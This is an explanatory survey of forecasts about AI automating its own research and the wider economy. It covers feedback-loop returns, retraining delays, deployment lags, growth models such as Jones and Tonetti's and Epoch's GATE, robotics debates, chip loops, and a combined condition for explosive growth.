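| Speed at which tools for parallel work improve | Effect of automating AI research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research labour and compute | The loop accelerates as in the standard equations |
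| More slowly than that supply, but faster than the technology itself | The loop accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster but doesn't keep accelerating |

The loop would not necessarily accelerate even if past returns to research were above 1, but returns below 1 would rule out acceleration as long as the other inputs stayed fixed.

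AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain, after which a growing AI workforce could reach the new limit. Each AI could also become more intelligent, even without adding more researchers. For now, AI researchers are held back by a lack of variety, since copies of one model tend to share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

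There is little evidence on how large the limit is. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed.

This could mean that additional agents duplicate one another's work, or that the agents have found every improvement they can. To tell these apart, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, finding the point at which more agents stop helping, and then repeating the test with better coordination tools.

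### Retraining

A better training algorithm improves the AI researchers only after the company has used it to train a new model, which can take months. The differential equations leave out this delay.

Ord shows how much the delay between improvements affects growth. Suppose capability starts at 2 and grows continuously at a rate equal to its own square. It reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If it instead increases by its own square once per unit of time, it goes from 2 to 6, 42 and 1,806, growing faster than exponentially but never reaching infinity. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large the gain per cycle.

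Forethought replies that training runs can get shorter as algorithms improve. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a similar possibility in 1985. If AI did the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling halved the time to the next, delays of two years, one year, six months and so on would add up to only four years. With AI software, however, if a new algorithm halves the computing power needed for a training run, a company can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

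Ord doubts that the delay can shrink indefinitely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools account for only a small part of its ability, and improving pretraining takes months. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while automation shortened the loop, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off. Retraining would therefore limit the top speed but not prevent the acceleration. The *AI 2027* forecasters added retraining to their model in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

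### Gains that need scale or run out

Some new algorithms outperform older ones only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress in pretraining was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but 1.5-fold for small ones. A company whose training compute had stopped growing might therefore gain less from new algorithms than past trends imply.

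Suppose, as an extreme case, that capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising efficiency from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the company has more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an explanation for the pattern that would make it less of an obstacle. AI companies expected to keep adding chips, so they looked for algorithms that work at large scale. AI researchers limited to a fixed supply of chips might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

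The loop could also stall because AI improves only some parts of training. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them need almost none, overall efficiency only doubles. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures. They therefore think temporary growth spurts are very likely. A company could then meet the 15% condition for several generations of models and stop meeting it once the easily checked improvements ran out.

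## What sets the date of broad automation

Faster AI research would bring forward the day when AI can do most jobs, but AI would be doing most of them only after a deployment lag. elDiarioAR's *La ilusión de los nuevos empleos y el problema de la distribución* points out that an occupation doesn't disappear on the day its tasks become technically automatable. Companies have to reorganise, the technology has to get cheaper, regulators have to settle the rules and the liability, and customers have to accept the result. Automating physical jobs also requires robots.

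### Causes of the deployment lag

The lag depends partly on cost. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a condition for using AI on a task that amounts to:

cost advantage of AI = (AI's output per hour ÷ a person's) × (hourly wage ÷ hourly cost of AI)

An employer switches to AI when its speed relative to a person, divided by its hourly cost relative to the person's wage, reaches 1. If AI works half as fast as a person but costs a tenth as much per hour, the ratio is 5. If it works equally fast but costs twice the wage, the ratio is 0.5 and the person keeps the job. A chip shortage makes AI more expensive to run, which protects low-paid jobs longest and AI researchers much less, because their salaries are high. However, chip supply is growing quickly. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* puts this year's capital spending by Microsoft,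 Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle at more than $800 billion.

Firms also have to rearrange their work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes production as a sequence of steps and calls an unbroken run of steps done by AI a chain. Suppose AI can do nine of the ten steps in processing an insurance claim, but not the fifth. An employee has to take over the claim for that step and then hand it back. Once AI can do the fifth step, the firm can drop both handovers and redesign the job. A small improvement in AI can therefore raise productivity a lot, after earlier improvements that hardly changed it.

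Laws and customers can delay automation even when AI is cheap and firms are ready to use it. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist, gives the example of cancer drugs. AI could invent any number of compounds, but each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

Models represent some of these obstacles better than others. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tries several values for the share of tasks that machines never take over, which is the closest parameter to legal and customer resistance. It could represent a permanent ban on AI judges, but not a five-year wait for permission to run driverless lorries, because that delay is temporary.

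| What has to happen | Closest parameter | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes cheaper than people | Cost of AI relative to wages | Benjamin Jones |
| Companies build enough chips and data centres | Extra cost of expanding quickly | *GATE* |
| Robots become good at physical work | How fast machines improve, and how much this varies between tasks | Jones and Tonetti |
| Firms reorganise | Cost of coordinating the steps of production | Demirer and colleagues |
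| Laws and customers allow it | Share of tasks that people always do | Jones and Tonetti |

In Jones and Tonetti's model, employers switch to a machine as soon as it costs less than a person. A forecaster who expects employers to hesitate has to add that delay separately.

### How *GATE* works

In Epoch AI's *GATE*, an imaginary planner makes every investment decision, aiming for the highest present value of consumption over time. The model repeats this loop:

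1. The planner invests in chips, data centres and chip factories, and in research on hardware and software. Together these determine the supply of effective compute.
2. The planner divides the compute between training more capable models and running more copies of existing ones.
3. Those two amounts determine the share of labour tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each task.
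4. The people whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good. The user chooses between these extremes.
5. Human and AI labour combine with capital, and optionally with a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land, to produce output.
6. The planner sets aside part of the output for consumption and reinvests the rest, which starts the loop again.

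Adjustment costs slow this loop by making it expensive to add chips or other capital quickly, so the planner spreads construction over a longer period even when faster automation would be beneficial. The user can raise these costs to represent, for example, a shortage of chip factories. Limits on energy and on the heat released by so much computing can also slow growth.

In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute automation will take, so it can invest heavily before there is evidence that AI works. Real investors don't know this, so an optional extension has investors learn it from results, which may lead them to invest more slowly. Another extension represents companies that spend too little on research because others share the benefits.

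Even with both extensions, the delays in *GATE* come mainly from investment and construction. In the model, enough computing power automates bricklaying in the same way as bookkeeping. A forecaster who thinks robots will lag behind office software should therefore expect broad automation later than *GATE* predicts.

### Weak links

Automating most tasks need not make an economy much richer if the remaining tasks are essential. Jones and Tonetti call those tasks weak links. Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of:

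[1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1. Making 90% of the economy's tasks free then raises output tenfold, which is the most that improving those tasks can achieve. The table also applies the formula to two of Jones and Tonetti's examples: software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, and cognitive labour, which makes up about a third if it earns half of all labour income.

| Elasticity | Free software | Free cognitive labour | 90% of tasks free |
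|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.67 (Davidson's 2023 model) | 1.04 times | 2.25 times | 100 times |

The formula assumes that everyone stays in their present job. If people started out doing all the work and then moved to the remaining tenth of tasks, as in Davidson's model, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future do allow people to move.

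Some evidence supports the low elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also cite computing's share of US business income, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper.

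Weak links limit output more directly than they limit automation. An economy in which machines did 90% of today's paid work would count as broadly automated even if GDP had only tripled. A forecast of modest growth therefore does not, by itself, imply that broad automation will come late.

### What past automation suggests

To estimate how fast machines take over work, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several US industries and in private business as a whole. The tasks had to be ones that people could do and that already existed at the start of the period. The tool then estimated how automated each task was at intervals of about a decade.

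By this measure, machines did 33% of private business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official data on output, productivity and incomes, and concluded that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs.

In their model, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because employers switch from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had still improved as they did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the growth that increases in labour and capital can't explain.

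As Jones and Tonetti acknowledge in their January 2026 draft, the ChatGPT estimates are the weakest part of the method. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The 81% figure is easy to misread. Judged by the work of 1950, broad automation has already happened, but people still earned 58% of business income in 2023 because they had moved into the tasks that machines couldn't do.

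### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model first with machines improving at the pace of private business since 1950, then with machines everywhere improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

With the first setting, the January draft put output per person 4% above its previous trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. The March draft lowered the 2060 figure to 13%. Charles Jones's May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) show gains of 4% and 15% at what appear to be the same dates. All three sets of results came before the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the Jones and Tonetti paper in November 2026.

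With the computer-industry setting, growth in the March draft passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The difference between the settings depends on how strongly automation feeds back into further automation. Jones and Tonetti approximate this with:

feedback = [growth in human productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)] ÷ GDP growth

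Growth eventually explodes when the result is above 1. With human productivity growing at 0.5% a year, σ at 0.3 and GDP growing at 3%, the private business rate of 1.7% gives just under 1, and the computer industry's 4% gives about 2. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, even the 1.7% rate would give 1.3.

The automation rate is a better guide to the date of broad automation than the growth figures are. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, the number left would halve in 41 years, compared with 17 years at 4%. Automation is faster than this in the simulations because the rate rises over time, but the choice of setting still moves the date by decades.

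### Disagreements about the parameters

Critics doubt that AI will follow either historical pattern. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because removing them would be most profitable. The essay also proposes adding digital workers as a separate input that grows with investment in AI. This could relieve the shortage of human labour that causes most of the slowdown in the model's results. The essay offers no alternative forecast and concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

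Another critique, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts most of the model but predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030. The elasticity would then matter little, because people would no longer be the weak link, although energy might be. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. Its main evidence is METR's time-horizon trend, which is based on software tasks and doesn't show how soon robots could do physical work such as rewiring a house.

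Some economists who expect AI to advance very quickly still predict moderate economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% instead.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, models the economy up to 2030. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, and the workers it displaces must look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Charles Jones, who worked on both models, has been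 a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of one of his articles.

Even the extreme scenario does not reach broad automation in 2030. AI does less than half of the cognitive work in that scenario, and broad automation would also require automating physical work.

### Where companies will aim AI

How soon AI spreads also depends on what companies use it for. In their Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett cite economic figures to argue that automating ordinary work is the more profitable use.

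Erdil and Barnett start by arguing that little growth comes from research. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that privately funded research added about 0.2% a year to total factor productivity between 1988 and 2022. Over that period, total factor productivity grew by about 0.8% a year and labour productivity, or output per hour of labour, by about 1.9%. Erdil and Barnett reckon that public research contributed as much as private research. If so, all research together accounts for half of the growth in total factor productivity but only a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. About half of the growth in labour productivity came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings.

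Research accounts for much less spending than capital or labour as a whole. US businesses and government invest about $5 trillion a year in capital, while private research costs about $1 trillion. Employers spend roughly 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of 1% more research.

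One objection is that these figures understate the value of research. A company pays the full cost of a discovery but shares the benefits with rivals who copy it and customers who pay less, so it spends less on research than would be best for society. Erdil and Barnett answer that even on the generous assumption that research caused all growth in total factor productivity, 1% more research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, only half the effect of 1% more labour.

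The reply partly supports Erdil and Barnett's prediction of what companies will do. If a drug company can't keep most of the value of its discoveries, it has less reason to use scarce AI to make them. This applies less to AI companies, because they can keep a better algorithm secret.

Erdil and Barnett's figures also show where most of AI's economic value may come from, but they don't settle what AI will automate first. AI research employs few people compared with the rest of the economy, so a company could replace its own researchers with a small fraction of its AI workers and still sell most of its AI to offices. Anthropic does see a market in ordinary work. According to Truthdig, its stock-market filing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based on the economic value of the world's knowledge workers.

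### Adoption in 2026

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of US businesses used AI. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, which suggests that adoption lags less in work close to software.

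These surveys count a company that uses AI for a few emails the same as one that has automated a department. Profits are a somewhat better sign of how much the work has changed. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before.

National figures show little gain in productivity from AI. Jason Furman, an economist, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market boom that accompanied it. This increase comes from spending on AI and would appear even if nobody used the data centres. Furman describes the evidence of productivity gains as "debatable and not large".

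Garicano expected translators, customer service agents and programmers to be among the workers most affected by AI, but told Persuasion that none of these occupations had seen a large fall in work. Erdil and Barnett predicted that waves of visible job losses would come before AI transformed growth or science. AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic before any such waves had occurred, though they may still come.

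Slow adoption so far is weak evidence about what AI will eventually do. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a famous 2005 race for them. The lag could be shorter for AI than for electricity because a digital worker could help a firm reorganise around it, though this would not help with customers who want to deal with a person.

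### Robots and physical work

Physical work could delay broad automation even if every office adopted AI at once. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* by forecasting "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI and robots that could maintain and expand their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20.

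Self-sufficiency is stricter than broad automation in one respect, because it allows no human help. Lee thinks an AI-run society that used people only for manual work, directing them through cameras and earpieces, might be possible a decade or more before a self-sufficient one. He guesses that it would need at least tens of millions of people, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are scattered across the world and each needs someone nearby. That is still a small part of today's workforce. Someone could therefore share Lee's doubts about self-sufficiency and still expect machines to do most paid work well before AI can manage without people.

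Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their lack of intelligence, which better AI would fix in existing robots. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just enough force, which is harder for robots than dancing.

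Lee is also concerned about repair, because a robot that breaks down every week isn't worth buying when a person can work for decades. He says a simpler machine can often do 90% of a task more cheaply, with a person doing the rest. Once a good prototype exists, he expects that getting 100 million to a billion affordable, reliable robots into use will take another 10 to 20 years.

Cotra asks whether a clear trend in production would settle the question. If factories make 10,000 capable robots in the first year and double production every year, they will have made 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. If production triples every year instead, those totals take about 9 and 11 years. Such growth therefore implies roughly Lee's range, and the main disagreement is about when that first year will be.

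In the same example, the date depends heavily on how long the robots last. If each lasts only a year, about half of all those ever made are working at any time, and reaching a given number of working robots takes one year longer than if they never wore out. If each lasts a week, only about one in 75 is working, and the delay is six years. Repairs would help, but they would also need parts and labour.

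Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine running.

Cotra gives two answers. The first is that chip companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this know-how before anyone vanishes, because they can't expand fast enough to meet demand. This applies best to the chip factories. Automating a task at one of their thousands of suppliers is less profitable, so she expects general-purpose robots to do that work instead of machines designed for each job. The second answer is that more generally intelligent AI might recover lost knowledge by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and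 improving by trial and error.

Lee isn't sure that automating chip factories would bring such large gains. He suspects that most of their routine work is already automated, and that the remaining workers are there to fix machines when something unexpected goes wrong. If he is right, these last jobs are weak links of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe.

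## How AI research and the wider economy speed each other up

Automating chip factories would speed up AI research by giving researchers more chips. Abilities that AI gains through AI research may carry over to other jobs, and the money it earns in those jobs can pay for more research. A forecaster who gives separate dates for the automation of AI research and of the wider economy has to estimate how strong these effects are and how long each takes.

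### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which are useful for improving algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. In their model, better algorithms increase both kinds, but only narrow capabilities help find the next improvement. AI research can therefore keep speeding up while AI gets only slightly better at accounting or nursing.

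Algorithmic progress accelerates in this model if:

effect of past progress + effect of narrow capabilities > 1

Both terms are elasticities. They give the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic improvement when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, either directly or through more capable AI. The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate has an extra term:

effect of past progress + effect of narrow capabilities + change in passthrough > 1

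Passthrough is the percentage gain in broad capabilities from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. The extra term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, is the percentage change in passthrough. It is negative if each further improvement in algorithms helps less with ordinary work than the one before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first two terms add up to 1.3 and that each 1% gain in efficiency lowers the passthrough by 0.5%. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.8, so their growth slows down even as algorithmic progress accelerates. By the time algorithms are a thousand times as efficient, they improve about eight times as fast as at the start, but each improvement adds about 3% as much to broad capabilities. AI's usefulness in the wider economy therefore grows at about a quarter of its original pace.

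The passthrough could fall because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. More training of the usual kind might make AI superhuman at tuning algorithms, while a shortage of data holds it back in practical work. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in a field such as biology may also depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback than AI research does.

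Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily each time training compute has multiplied. The index is weak evidence about broad capabilities because, like METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic, it mostly reflects tasks that are easy to score.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division into two kinds is a simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to mathematics, games and most programming, because their results are easy to check. It would have some effect on the economy, but a very uneven one.

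### How gains could carry over

Narrow progress in AI research could become broad if it produces AI that learns from little data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover algorithms that need few examples and keep updating the model while it works. Suppose an AI needs 10,000 recorded cases to learn a kind of insurance work, and an insurer can supply 100 a week. Collecting the data would take almost two years. With an algorithm that needs only 100 cases, it would take one week. A single discovery of this kind could shorten the wait for data in many occupations at once.

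Abundant AI labour could also help automate other work. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert AI researchers at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. A company could assign a thousand of them to each of a thousand occupations to build practice tasks and collect feedback. Paleka predicts that other work will be automated soon after AI research is, and this prediction depends on such an effort. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design these tasks, though developers are only beginning to learn how to make good ones.

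More AI labour doesn't speed up slow feedback. A researcher can find out within hours or days whether a change to a small training run worked, but testing a new way of teaching children to read takes months, however many AI workers design the lessons. Cunningham and colleagues also consider it plausible that research agents will improve benchmark scores but remain poor at major breakthroughs. Such agents might never find an algorithm that learns new jobs easily, in which case their work would lead only to more narrow improvements.

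### Paying for computing power

An AI company that sells to other industries can spend the money on chips and data, which make its AI more capable and bring in further sales. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and find that progress accelerates if three contributions total more than 1:

- the core loop, in which more capable AI finds better algorithms
- economic output that pays for more training compute and data, which raise capabilities directly
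- economic output that pays for more experiment compute and for running more AI researchers, which improve algorithms

The contribution from training compute and data doesn't require AI to do any AI research. If it were above 1 by itself, AI that was useful only in ordinary jobs could start an acceleration, because the revenue it brought in would pay for training its successors. Broad automation could then come first, while AI companies still relied on human researchers.

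"Output" in this model can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue, and the choice greatly affects the result. Each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points to the capabilities index, and the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. Together, these trends imply that doubling training compute doubles revenue (10 to the power 4.5 ÷ 15 is 2.0), which is just enough to pay for the next doubling. For a single company, this contribution would be about 1, and any help from AI with the research would raise the total.

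That estimate is probably too high. Customers learned to use AI during the same years, so better models don't account for all the new revenue. A company that improves along with its rivals may also have to cut its prices. And once it buys more than a modest share of the world's chips, its growth will drive up their price.

The same arithmetic gives a very small effect for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If the index rises by 40 points in that time, doubling training compute would raise output by about 0.09%.

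For now, AI companies can grow even if the wider economy doesn't. External investment pays for most of their spending, so investors' expectations matter more than current revenue. But the companies can't keep growing faster than the economy for long. Five large technology companies already spend more than $800 billion a year on capital. If that spending tripled annually, as AI companies' revenue typically has, it would exceed US GDP within four years. Before then, either the growth of computing power has to slow or AI has to make the economy much larger, which would require a good deal of automation outside AI research.

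Economic growth also benefits consumers more than AI companies, which can't spend consumers' gains on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which people value chatbots at far more than the companies earn from them.

### Designing and building chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the software loop from two hardware loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories and the chips.

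Forethought also estimates the returns for the two hardware loops. For chip technology, it starts from a historical figure of about 5. Human thinking is only part of the input to hardware research, and if its share is 60%, the figure falls to 3. Better chips also let companies train more capable AI, which might double the figure to 6. Forethought then lowers it to about 4 because the easiest discoveries come first. It makes a further reduction, without giving a number, because experts think current chip designs are approaching physical limits. It still expects the result to be comfortably above 1.

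The estimate for chip production starts with returns of 1, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Any improvement in robot technology raises the returns. Scarce minerals could lower them, although innovation has more than made up for past shortages.

| Loops that AI has automated | Returns of the newly added loop | Chance that this loop would accelerate alone | Chance that all the automated loops together would accelerate |
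|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Software and chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

When loops run together, their returns add up, so the combined chances are higher. Forethought calls the odds very rough, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. All the loops would also be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little help in research.

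The loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest, because hardware takes years to build. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* allows five to 20 years for the loops beyond algorithms, compared with a few months for the software loop. Growth could still eventually become very fast by historical standards. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses standard data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

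New chip designs may have an effect sooner than new factories. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that pace, chips less than seven months old supply about half of the total, so a better design spreads quickly once factories can make it. The chips also need data centres to run in. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled in the past three years were worth $85 billion, about a tenth of what the five technology companies now spend in a year.

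### One condition for all the loops

Davidson and colleagues combine these loops in their innovation-network model, in which AI can do a different share of the work in each sector. Their condition for explosive growth, meaning growth that gets faster and faster until the model reaches infinity at some date (a "singularity"), is:

f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A ÷ (1 − α) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
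|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of tasks in producing goods and services that AI does | 0 to 1 |
| f_S, f_H, f_A | Share of tasks that AI does in software research, hardware research and general research | 0 to 1 |
| r_S | Returns to software research | 1 |
| r_H | Returns to hardware research | 5 |
| r_A | Returns to general research | 0.53 |
| 1 − α | Labour's share of income (α is capital's share) | About two thirds |

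Each term measures how much additional AI labour eventually results from 1% more AI labour:

- **Software research.** Research effort rises by f_S per cent and software efficiency by r_S times as much. The same chips can then run that many more AI workers.
- **Hardware research.** Research effort rises by f_H per cent, and each dollar buys r_H times that percentage more computing power.
- **Goods and services.** Output at first rises by f_Y × (1 − α) per cent. Part of the extra output goes into machines and buildings, which raise output again, and these repeated gains multiply the first one by 1 ÷ (1 − α). The two factors cancel, so output and the money available for chips rise by f_Y per cent.
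- **General research.** Technology in the rest of the economy improves by r_A f_A per cent. Investment multiplies this gain by 1 ÷ (1 − α) too, and nothing cancels it.

If the terms add up to more than 1, each 1% increase in AI labour eventually leads to a further increase of more than 1%, and growth keeps speeding up. If they add up to less than 1, each round of feedback is smaller than the last. Automation can still raise growth, but growth then settles at a steady rate.

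The table applies the condition to several mixtures of automation.

| What AI does | Software research | Hardware research | General research | Goods and services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13% of tasks in every sector | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.01 |
| All software research, 5% of tasks elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.34 |
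| 20% of tasks everywhere except software research | 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| All production of goods and services, no research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All general research, nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

Automating software research alone is a borderline case, because its returns are exactly 1. Small amounts of automation elsewhere raise the total clearly above 1, mostly because of hardware research.

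The fourth row shows that automation can produce a similar total even if people still do all the software research. Acceleration in this model therefore doesn't depend on automating AI research first. Automating research doesn't guarantee acceleration either, since AI could do all general research without reaching the threshold. Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models reaches a compatible conclusion, finding that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

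### How firm the threshold is

The threshold of 13% is low because the model adds up feedback from every sector. In their column, Davidson and colleagues write that automating 8% of tasks would already double the economy's steady growth rate. Further automation raises growth more steeply near the threshold because the rounds of feedback shrink more slowly. An initial gain of 1 grows to 2 in total if each round is half the size of the one before, and to 10 if each is nine tenths the size.

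The result depends heavily on the hardware figure, which describes a long period of very rapid progress in chips. If physical limits reduced r_H from 5 to 1.5, AI would have to do 23% of tasks in every sector, instead of 13%, before growth became explosive. With the lower r_H, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere would give a total of 1.16 instead of 1.34. According to the column, automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in goods production, although the values above imply a ratio of five.

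The software figure matters even more if AI research is automated first. With AI doing 5% of the work elsewhere, the total exceeds 1 only if r_S is above 0.66. Forethought considers values from 0.5 to 2 reasonable. Its estimates are not independent support for the growth model, because Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden helped develop the model and also did the mathematical work behind Forethought's note.

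### The six-year simulation

The condition gives a threshold but no date. Someone who accepts every number in it still has to forecast when AI will do a given share of the work in each sector. Also, a total just above 1 can mean a very slow acceleration.

Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI suddenly takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years of this jump, so a forecaster has to add the time AI takes to reach that level of automation. If AI took over software research gradually, with 5% automation elsewhere, the total would pass 1 once AI did 66% of the research, but the acceleration would be weak at first.

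The simulation also takes its starting growth rates from recent trends in AI software and chips. Growth in chips depends on investment, which can't keep rising at its recent rate unless the economy grows too. The assumed investment rates therefore affect the timing, although they don't appear in the condition.

Slower starting growth means a later singularity. In equations of this type, halving every starting growth rate, including that of human labour, doubles the time to every later point, so six years become 12. A simplified version with a single loop shows how the total and the starting growth rate interact:

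years to the singularity = 1 ÷ [(total − 1) × starting growth rate]

The next table uses a starting growth rate of 50% a year because that rate gives roughly six years in the main case. The other figures are illustrations and do not come from the full simulation.

| What AI does | Total | Starting growth of 50% a year | Starting growth of 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of tasks elsewhere | 1.34 | 6 years | 12 years |
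| All software research, 1.5% of tasks elsewhere | 1.10 | 20 years | 39 years |
| 13% of tasks in every sector | 1.01 | About 150 years | About 310 years |

Growth in the last row is technically explosive, but it would look ordinary for a lifetime. Davidson and colleagues likewise warn in their column that an economy near the threshold may take many decades to reach the singularity. Even in the first row, the growth rate only doubles by the halfway point. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, when the model is least reliable.

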